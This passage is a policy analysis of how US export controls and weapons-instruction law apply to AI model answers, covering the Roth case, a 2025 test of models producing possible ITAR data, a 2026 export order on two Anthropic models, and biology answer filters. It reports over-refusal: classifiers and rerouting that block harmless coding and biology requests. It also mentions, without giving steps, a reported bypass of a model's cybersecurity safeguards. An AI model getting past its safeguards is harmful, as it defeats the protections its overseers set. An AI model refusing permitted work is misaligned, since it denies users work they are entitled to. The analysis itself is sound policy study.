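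The rule requires knowledge, which protects an ordinary teacher. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and that officials may infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoids finding out. A lecturer who suspects that one student in a thousand might someday misuse a biology course falls far short of that standard. BIS can also notify people that a particular activity needs a licence, as the Commerce Department did with its "is informed" letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Not having received a notice is no defence.

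The wording still worries people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, imagine an American on a safety team who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for weapons use. They argue that this should not count as assisting in the design of a weapon. They are probably right, since the tester knows of no weapons programme that the work would help. But they point out that BIS had not said so explicitly, and a researcher who could face prison for guessing wrong may prefer not to run the test.

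### Teaching someone who plans an attack

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the Senate repeatedly approved a ban on such instruction, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it, partly because of free speech concerns. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers also have legitimate reasons to teach people how to make explosives. The Justice Department then reported that criminals had used widely available manuals and would continue to do so, and that Congress could address the problem without violating the First Amendment.

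The resulting law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), leaves the manuals legal but creates two offences, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The first is teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving that information to a particular person, knowing that the person intends to use it for such a crime.

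Neither offence depends on whether the information is secret. A chemistry teacher can lawfully explain a reaction from a textbook, but may commit a crime by explaining it to a student who the teacher knows plans to use it to bomb a building. This test is narrower than the export rule, because the teacher must know what the student intends. Under section 744.6, it can be enough to know that a service "may" benefit a weapons programme.

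The focus on particular people also makes the law easier to defend in court. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision, the government can punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to incite imminent crime and are likely to succeed. Later cases suggest the government has more leeway when someone teaches particular people how to commit a specific offence, according to the Congressional Research Service. A chatbot conversation looks more like teaching an individual than publishing a manual. The law applies to companies as well as people, but it is unclear whether a company "knows" what a user has told its model if no employee has read the conversation.

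### The professor and his students

The prosecution of J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, depended on who had access to his research. In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company he partly owned, to develop devices that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of small military drones. Roth, an expert on plasma, worked on the project as a consultant. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals from the work.

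Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate students for the second phase: Truman Bonds, who was American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. After the company objected to Dai, Roth and the company agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the weekly reports and worked with a test device built for the project. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to the device several times. Bonds could lawfully read the reports that Roth was convicted of sharing with Dai. The government did not have to prove that either foreign student meant any harm.

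When Roth proposed Nourgostar as Dai's replacement, the university referred him to its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. He told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him to take nothing from the second phase on his upcoming trip to China. He took a printed report, project files on a flash drive and a related weapons proposal on his laptop. Nobody opened the files during the trip, but he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

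Roth's public-domain argument was wrong because the new test results were not public, even though he had already published on the same subject, plasma and flight. The project also did not qualify as fundamental research, because the Air Force was paying for it and the contract limited who could see the results. LBNL notes that under the ITAR, such limits are enough to end that status, even at a university.

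In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting military items or services without a licence. On appeal he argued instead that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. Judge Boyce Martin, who had also written the *Junger* opinion on encryption code, rejected this argument in January 2011. He held that the controls covered every stage of a project whose final goal was a military drone.

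Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled items. The court disagreed and required only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. This still gave him some protection, because the trial judge had told the jury to acquit if Roth had made an honest mistake or believed in good faith that he was acting legally. But he had signed the subcontract and ignored Witherspoon's warning, so the jury had good reason to reject that explanation. Martin added that people who export military data are unlike ordinary citizens who accidentally break complicated tax rules, though most chatbot users are much more like those citizens.

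### What a model can know about the person asking

Exporters also have to rely on what strangers tell them. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller may generally accept a customer's account unless a "red flag" comes up. The seller must then ask questions and, if the answers do not resolve the concern, stop the sale or consult BIS. One of BIS's examples of a red flag is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

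A model could follow much of this guidance by accepting an ordinary explanation, asking a question when the request does not fit it, and taking account of everything the user has said in the conversation. But an exporter usually has a company name, a delivery address and a payment to compare with the customer's story. Lying to an exporter is also risky, because misrepresenting material facts in export documents is an offence. Someone who lies to a chatbot about being a vaccine researcher risks very little, and can try another story in a new conversation if the first one fails.

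A claim like this is evidence that a user is harmless only if harmless users are more likely to make it than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of a million people asking about a sensitive subject are dangerous, and that half of the dangerous people and half of the rest claim to be researchers. One in 10,000 of those who make the claim is dangerous, the same proportion as among everyone who asks. If users learn that the claim unlocks answers, dangerous users have more reason to make it, and it could become a slight warning sign.

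A clear statement of hostile intent is much more informative, because people with innocent purposes rarely say they want to poison someone. Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous users reveal their intent, and that one in 100,000 harmless users appears to do so, perhaps because of a joke or a crime novel. The model would flag about five real threats and ten false alarms. One in three of the people flagged would be dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 of all users. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company should act on such statements even though doing so would miss 95 of the 100 dangerous users.

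The Chemical Weapons Convention's consistency condition offers a way to test a stated purpose rather than take it on trust. Someone writing a school essay on gas in the First World War needs to know who used it and why governments later banned it. Questions about how to manufacture it don't fit the essay. A knowledgeable liar can invent a story that fits, so the check works best against people who know little about the field, who may also be the people a model could help most.

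Identity is harder to fake than purpose but costs more to check. A company has to collect documents, pay people to review them and turn away users who have no recognised employer, so the trusted access programmes for biology cover only some users. Export law mostly relies on nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR allow Americans to share certain biological technology without a licence with nationals of the 43 Australia Group members, but sharing it with other foreigners often requires one. Applied to AI models, this rule would let in a malicious Canadian and keep out a harmless vaccine researcher from a non-member country. The failed separation between Bonds and Dai also suggests that checking one member of a laboratory may not keep the answers from everyone else there.

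AI companies do not have to make every judgement before their models answer. BIS does not generally expect banks to check payments for red flags as they happen, but recommends that they investigate afterwards and refuse further business if they cannot resolve the concern. An AI company could likewise review suspicious conversations and close the accounts, although the user would already have the answer. For some high-risk transactions, however, BIS recommends checking the parties' names against certain lists in real time, and an AI company might similarly reserve immediate checks for the most dangerous subjects.

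### What changes for the four kinds of question

For a textbook principle, a purpose test almost always permits an answer. A user who asks why chlorine disinfects a swimming pool should not have to give a reason for asking. If the same user has just described a plan to gas a neighbour, the model should refuse, even though the explanation is in any school library. Refusing may provide little protection, but 842(p) treats this kind of help as criminal when the person giving it knows about the plan.

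Similarly, the EAR's publication exclusion would permit a summary of one published paper whatever the reader had said, but the rules about purpose could forbid it. An AI company could combine the two approaches by letting its model discuss public papers freely unless the conversation contains clear signs of hostile intent. That exception would affect very few readers and would not require anyone to prove who they are.

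When a user asks a model to synthesize many sources, the stated purpose can help determine how much detail to include. A journalist covering vaccine policy and a virologist planning a study might both ask for a review of the same literature, but the journalist rarely needs the laboratory methods. If the model omits those methods by default, a dangerous user gains nothing by posing as a journalist. Posing as a virologist might still work, so verifying the user's identity would matter most when the review includes the methods.

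A model can usually learn the most about a user's purpose when the user asks for advice on their own work, because they have to describe the work to get useful help. A student whose yeast will not grow has to say what the experiment is, and the details support the student's explanation. Someone working on a weapon has to either describe that work or disguise it as a legitimate project. Changing the technical details may make the advice less useful, but many legitimate experiments use the same methods as dangerous ones, and in those cases the user may only have to lie about the reason.

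## The 2025 test of whether AI answers are controlled exports

Roth shared reports from a known project, and prosecutors could name the people who received them. A chatbot's answer has no such history, because the model composes it when someone asks. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group, tested whether AI models already give answers that would need an export licence. It described the results in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article on the national security law website Just Security. The institute argues that such answers can be controlled, because the ITAR and EAR define technical information by what people need it for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

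### What the test found

The institute worked with an expert who had previously assessed whether particular items fell under the ITAR for the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). They tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of military items on the US Munitions List. They asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Each model produced information that they judged likely to qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category, though not necessarily the same one.

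The institute calls the test a proof of concept. The test showed that the models could produce such information but did not measure how often they would, and nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy. The institute also kept the categories secret to keep the article from becoming a guide to evading the ITAR. The result therefore can't be applied to nuclear, chemical or biological questions in particular.

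The article does not describe a search for published sources of the answers, but an answer that only repeats a public-domain manual is not technical data, however detailed it is. The article also does not compare the answers with what the same person could have found in a library, so the test is evidence about legal status, not uplift. The lack of an accuracy check may weaken even the evidence about legal status, because it is hard to see how an invented specification could be necessary for making anything.

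### When a summary becomes new information

The institute accepts that many answers repeat public information and fall within the exclusions. It gives three reasons why other answers may fall outside them. First, a model can combine scattered public facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate from them, and so produce controlled information that appears in none of its sources.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) discusses commercial services that charge high prices for retrieving information and organising it "in a useful way". Information from these services stays outside the EAR if it is also in a public library or has been published in any form. The supplement is no longer part of the regulations, but its reasoning still fits the current rule, which depends on whether information is available to the public, not on who compiled it. On this reasoning,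 a model that collects fifty public facts and puts them in a sensible order has not created anything new.

The legal position changes when the model draws a conclusion. Suppose one paper reports that the antibodies from a vaccine fall by half within a year, and another reports that people who have lost half their antibodies catch the disease more often. A table with both findings only organises them. The conclusion that people may need a booster after a year is in neither paper, although an immunologist would probably reach it at once. Patent law has a test for a similar problem, which is whether a skilled person would have found an invention obvious. The EAR's publication rule has no such test, so it gives little help in deciding how small a step counts as new.

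Selection falls between organising facts and drawing conclusions from them. If ten published methods for growing a mushroom contradict one another and a model picks the one that works, every instruction in its answer is already in print, but the recommendation may not be. BIS's answer about commercial services suggests that this is still organisation. Yet the booster conclusion saves an immunologist a few seconds, while good selection could save a grower months of failed attempts. Judge Warren worried about this kind of help in the Progressive case. The legal distinction between organising and concluding is therefore a poor guide to uplift.

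A new conclusion is controlled only if it is also "required" for an item on the control list, and advice about boosters is not. The institute supports its argument by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said these models are "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". His remark describes how models can work in general, but it does not show that any particular answer was new. The article does not separate answers that repeated a source from answers that went beyond one, so the test shows little about how often synthesis produces controlled information.

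An AI company could still use a version of this idea by asking whether an answer supplies a step that is needed to cause harm and missing from the published sources. This would be narrower than restricting every synthesis of published information on a sensitive subject. However, the company would have to know the literature well enough to notice what is missing, and the test would allow an answer that helped mainly by selecting the right information from published sources.

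### Publication channels and private replies

The institute's second reason is that information counts as public only if it meets the legal definition. The EAR accept any website open to the public, but the ITAR list specific channels, such as second-class mailing privileges granted by the US government (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Some of what a model learned from the internet may therefore count as published under the EAR but not as public domain under the ITAR.

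The State Department interpreted the ITAR even more strictly in 2015, when it said that the regulations already required people to get government authorisation before releasing technical data to the public. Export Law Blog objected that the department had described the public domain very differently in the litigation over Bernstein's encryption code. If the department was right in 2015, technical data that someone posted without permission may remain controlled, and a model that repeats it may be exporting it even though anyone can find the page.

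This second argument is much stronger for military data than for ordinary biology and chemistry, where the EAR usually apply. It is also of little practical use to an AI company, because a model generally can't trace a sentence to the training document it came from, let alone establish whether the person who posted that document had permission.

The third reason is that a private reply is not a publication. The current wording, in eCFR's *Published*, covers technology that "has been made available to the public" without restrictions on sharing it further. A user may be free to share a chatbot's reply, but only that user has it when the model sends it.

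One possible objection is that anyone can open an account and ask the same question, just as anyone can subscribe to a journal. BIS's 2011 answers went further and treated a factory tour as publicly available if it was open to everyone, including competitors, for a reasonable fee. The comparison works fairly well for general explanations, which vary little from one user to the next, but badly for tailored advice. Every subscriber gets the same journal and every visitor sees the same factory, whereas a model writes a different reply each time, partly from what the user has told it.

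The third reason also depends on the other two. A published paper is still published when someone emails it to one colleague, and a private reply that only restates public facts should be treated the same way. Privacy matters only when the answer contains information that is new or that never reached the public through an accepted channel.

The controls therefore do not cover a textbook principle or the content of one published paper, at least under the EAR. They also do not cover a synthesis that only organises published material, but they may cover one that adds a conclusion needed to make a controlled item. Advice on the asker's own work is the most likely to be controlled, at least where it concerns a listed item, because it is usually both new and private. The institute thinks the most significant danger from future models may be their use as on-demand consultants that can revise designs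 and solve problems.

### Who exports the answer

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. When a user in China gets controlled information from an American model, the institute reasons that the user is the recipient, so the exporter must be the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The company decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could still be liable even if a user tricked the model. The institute limits this argument to models that a company runs itself and does not address those whose weights anyone can download.

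BIS had reached a different conclusion about cloud computing. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that firms renting out computing power are not exporting the data their customers produce with it, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, since an exporter must be in the United States, and BIS did not name another exporter. BIS said providers do not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but warned that they still need a licence if they know their service will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work.

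An AI company could cite this opinion in its defence, but its situation is quite different. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on a description in which the provider could not see what program the customer was running, and it warned that other facts might lead to other obligations. An AI company supplies the model, can usually inspect the conversation, and often provides knowledge the user did not have. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) also left the issue open, finding that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server does not receive an export of software, but that "there may be export of technology" when the processed data is sent back.

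The cloud opinions are a better guide when a user asks the model to put uploaded measurements in a table than when a user asks how to fix a manufacturing problem, because the measurements came from the user. When the model provides the fix, the institute's view that the company is the exporter seems right, although that view rests on an argument from definitions and not on a court ruling or a BIS decision.

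When the institute wrote its article, neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model answers. The closest later action came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department treated remote access to two Anthropic models as an export, although three opinions still on BIS's website supported the opposite view, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The June order concerned access to whole models, so it did not settle when a single answer is controlled or whether a private reply can count as published.

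### The developers' bind

The institute thinks that if AI companies are exporters, none of their three options is workable. The first is to check each answer against export law before sending it, but an expert may need hours to classify technical information, and the result also depends on who receives it and where. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about who and where they are.

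They could instead block every subject that the ITAR and EAR cover. Those subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other ordinary engineering, so the models would lose much of their value for research and teaching. Their only other option is to answer without export checks and risk breaking the law.

Automated classification may weaken the objection to checking each answer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tested whether language models could sort items into export control categories. Its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the preliminary results promising but says further tests need more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. Classifying a product from its description is easier than judging a reply that mixes public and new information. Even a perfect classifier would not reveal the user's nationality.

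A company also has more choice than the institute's three options suggest, because it can check some subjects closely and leave the rest alone. The institute recommends that the government take a similar approach, with strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for most dual-use items. It thinks companies probably can't meet a rule that allows no failures, because users can get around filters. A company that checked only some subjects would still risk breaking the law in the others, unless the agencies changed the rules or said how they would enforce them.

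### If a foreign model would answer anyway

The EAR allow BIS to remove or change a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources. The institute wants the government to consider foreign availability for AI too. If American models refuse large areas of engineering while models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot answer freely, American companies lose customers without hindering foreign weapons programmes. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare after the June 2026 order, similarly argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think it can regulate AI better at home.

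The Corson panel used much the same reasoning in 1982, when it advised against restricting research that the Soviet Union could get elsewhere. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI model. BIS can compare an American pump with a foreign one, but a model answers questions on thousands of subjects, and a foreign model may match it at explaining reactor physics and be much worse at diagnosing a failed experiment. The existing provisions work item by item, as the institute notes, and were not designed for a product that keeps generating new information.

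An AI company would therefore do best to treat foreign availability as part of uplift and judge it question by question. If a freely available foreign model gives an equally good answer, refusing probably achieves little. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' answers to justify its own, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. A company that stops refusing because a rival answers also gives that rival less reason to improve its safeguards.

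### Export law as an obstacle to safety testing

Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Law Reform Institute, argued in December 2025 that export controls can also make it harder to find out what a model would tell a would-be attacker. Developers ask specialists to test whether a model could help at each stage of making a biological weapon, and many of these specialists are foreign. If a test produces controlled information, showing it to a British colleague in California is a deemed export. Sharing a write-up of the results or discussing how to fix the problem may be one too.

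A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay the release, leave out the foreign experts, or go ahead without a licence and risk penalties. Using a model trained only on public data doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because testers look for new combinations of information, and confidential test results are not published.

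Current law allows some controlled information to be shared with foreigners without separate approval for each transfer. The EAR allow some licence-free sharing with nationals of Australia Group countries and have an exception for some biodefence work with foreign governments. Both agencies can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. The ITAR are stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so nearly every such transfer to a foreigner needs approval. For foreign employees who use unreleased models inside a company, the institute recommends technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, records of model use and regular audits. Universities and defence contractors already use such plans.

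OpenAI has asked for a broader solution. In a letter to the White House science office, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked that BIS and DDTC either give general authorisations for safety work with "vetted personnel" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or confirm that companies do not need them. The letter is good evidence that a major developer considers the rules a burden, but Lehane does not identify a test that the rules delayed or prevented, and OpenAI would benefit from lighter regulation.

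Bloomfield and colleagues propose guidance first, including faster reviews with guaranteed response times and a statement that genuine safety tests do not count as support for weapons. They also want a safe harbour, with a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying each time. It could be limited to people from low-risk countries, and organisations might have to screen staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records for the government and accept audits. These conditions would suit large developers better than small university groups, which might have the expertise but not the compliance staff.

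The same laws also give companies a reason to test, because a company may be responsible for the exports if its released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users. It therefore seems rather perverse that a company may need a licence to show a dangerous answer to one foreign specialist who could help prevent it, when an untested model might give the same answer to any foreign customer who asks. A safe harbour would remove the licensing obstacle to testing without excusing the company from any responsibility for what its released model tells foreign users.

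## The 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two whole AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not nuclear, chemical or biological information. But the episode led Anthropic to change what Fable 5 refuses, and the Commerce Department could use the same legal tool over weapons questions.

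### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

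On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

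On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

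### What an "is informed" letter does

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and public restrictions have often followed. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered nearly every foreigner.

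Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns particular countries, but the order restricted Canadians as much as Russians. The second belongs to a statute with its own procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes interagency review and public notice. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed that procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review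 and did not need to. But as S&P Global (2026) reported his answer, he was comparing the order with ordinary licence applications, so it does not settle the members' question about emerging technologies.

Just Security notes that Commerce can also send these letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. A letter about a model's biology answers might be easier to defend, because section 744.6 restricts exports and also services that support weapons programmes. Commerce might then not have to show that using a model is an export, though it would still have to connect the service to weapons work.

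### Whether using a model exports it

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government could be trying to control a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any access to it. Weights fit export law best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Controlling answers would raise the issues that the Law Reform Institute tested in 2025. Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models as a whole and didn't identify any particular answers.

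Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model is a deemed export only if it releases "technology" or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably releases neither. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS's opinions on cloud software suggest that access by users abroad is not an export either. Those opinions apply only if the user cannot download the software and receives no code or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

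The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the EAR do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to this. The government's argument also supports a much narrower control, because limiting bulk queries would hinder distillation without stopping anyone from asking a single question.

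### Whether Fable 5 was already published

The exclusion for published software gives Anthropic "a plausible out", according to Harvard Law Review. Fable 5 was on general release, and the EAR treat information as published if anyone can subscribe to it. The comparison to a journal subscription is weak, however, because Fable 5's subscribers never receive a copy of the model that they could pass on.

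The exclusion becomes more plausible if Commerce is right that access releases the technology, because Anthropic could then say it had released Fable 5's technology to the public three days before the order. Commerce would have to explain how access could reveal the technology to each foreign user without also making it public. It might answer that only large-scale distillation reveals anything important, but that would undermine its case for restricting ordinary users. This argument would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which was never on general release.

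### The government's case and its critics

The government's case is stronger as policy than as a reading of the EAR. A foreign intelligence service that can query a model gets much of the benefit of owning it, so a control limited to weights would miss an important risk. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) similarly says that access to a capability crosses the border even when the technology does not.

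Officials also argued that they had to act quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If he was right, the public may have had access to some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its Mythos 5 partners, and writing an ordinary rule would have taken too long. Mayer Brown calls Commerce's legal theory novel but thinks the public record provides a factual basis for the finding of risk. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation.

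Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, reporting that less capable public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, the bypass gave users little or no uplift. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. Lutnick's letter included no evidence that would help outsiders judge who was right.

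Critics also thought the order would work badly even if the danger was real. The R Street Institute points out that users can disguise their location and that the order did not stop an American from passing answers to a foreigner. It objects, too, that the government did not impose similar controls on GPT-5.5. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models.

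### No court ruling and no rule on model access

Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export. Similarly, the government relaxed its encryption controls before the courts finally settled whether they were legal.

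A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does not settle the question either. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as addressing remote access to "chips and servers". The rule also formally removed the control list entry for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that entry.

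The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. If the bill becomes law, Commerce will have a clearer basis for restricting access but will still have to decide which models to control and why.

### A refusal line that moved without a published rule

The government and Anthropic resolved the dispute differently for the two models. The first solution for Mythos 5 was trusted access, in which the government approved the recipients. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic changed what the model would answer. Working with the government, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

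The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the extra protection against the disruption to users.

Lutnick's order applied to whole models and set no standard for individual answers, but a stricter standard for some answers followed. Anthropic does not say that officials made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls, but a company whose newest models are offline worldwide has a strong reason to satisfy the government. The change affected users everywhere, and programmers had no published rule they could check to find out why Fable 5 had refused a harmless request.

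Government pressure may also raise a First Amendment question that a company's own refusals do not. If officials used an export order to control a model's answers, a court would first have to decide whether those answers are protected speech. If it decided they were, it might object to the officials' wide discretion, as the court did in *Bernstein*.

Anthropic's description of its classifiers shows how this kind of pressure could gradually broaden refusals. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says the technique in Amazon's report breached this margin but did not unlock any of the dangerous abilities unique to Mythos. If officials treat every breach of the margin as a breach of the real boundary, a company has reason to keep adding margins outside the old ones. Each new margin would block more ordinary work, even if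 the dangerous requests stayed the same.

A shared standard for judging these breaches might prevent this, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a breach on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to uplift, and Amazon's report would presumably have scored low on it if Anthropic's tests were right. But the companies benefit from low scores, so the standard would be more credible if government testers could check the scores. Uplift would be harder to score in biology, because testing laboratory advice can take much longer than testing computer code.

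The government still has considerable influence over where companies draw this line. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. That gives developers a reason to accept officials' requests even when no regulation requires it.

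### China's draft leaves out remote access

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control catalogue. The draft would ban the export of some, including core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Others would need a licence.

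China's published draft controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but they don't cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The draft therefore distinguishes between transferring a model and answering questions with it, a distinction that Commerce's order ignored. The draft is not final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

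The draft aims to keep valuable technology from leaving China. The exemption for remote access fits that aim because a company can sell answers abroad without giving away the model that produces them. The exemption also suits Chinese developers who want foreign customers, so it does not mean that Chinese officials consider every answer harmless.

The American order and the Chinese draft have opposite effects, but neither distinguishes between the four kinds of question. While the American order was in force, a foreign student could not ask Fable 5 why a reactor needs a moderator or get help with yeast that would not grow. Under the Chinese draft, the same student could put either question to a restricted Chinese model through its website, and someone seeking advice on a weapon could use the website too. Which of them got an answer would depend on the developer or on other Chinese laws.

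## How Anthropic and OpenAI limit biology answers

Neither the American export order nor the Chinese draft sets a rule for individual answers, so developers still decide which biology questions their models will answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict some of these answers for the public and offer more to scientists they have vetted. Anthropic's limits are easier to study because the company set them very broadly in June 2026 and changed them two months later.

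### A broad filter at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer relied on those filters because it was worried that well-resourced people would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work.

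The announcement supported the second reason with a test on a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The correct answers came from a company's unpublished experiments, so an exemption for published information would not have covered the predictions. But shell assembly is the simplest property of the virus to predict from genetic changes, and the test is better evidence of what the models can do in gene therapy than in weapons development.

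AI researchers objected to the rerouting soon after the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had said that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covers every subject, so a biologist could have triggered a fallback with nearly every question without changing it much. A fallback still produces an answer, and Opus 4.8's answer was probably good enough for a question such as why some vaccines need boosters.

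### Refusals on medical exam questions

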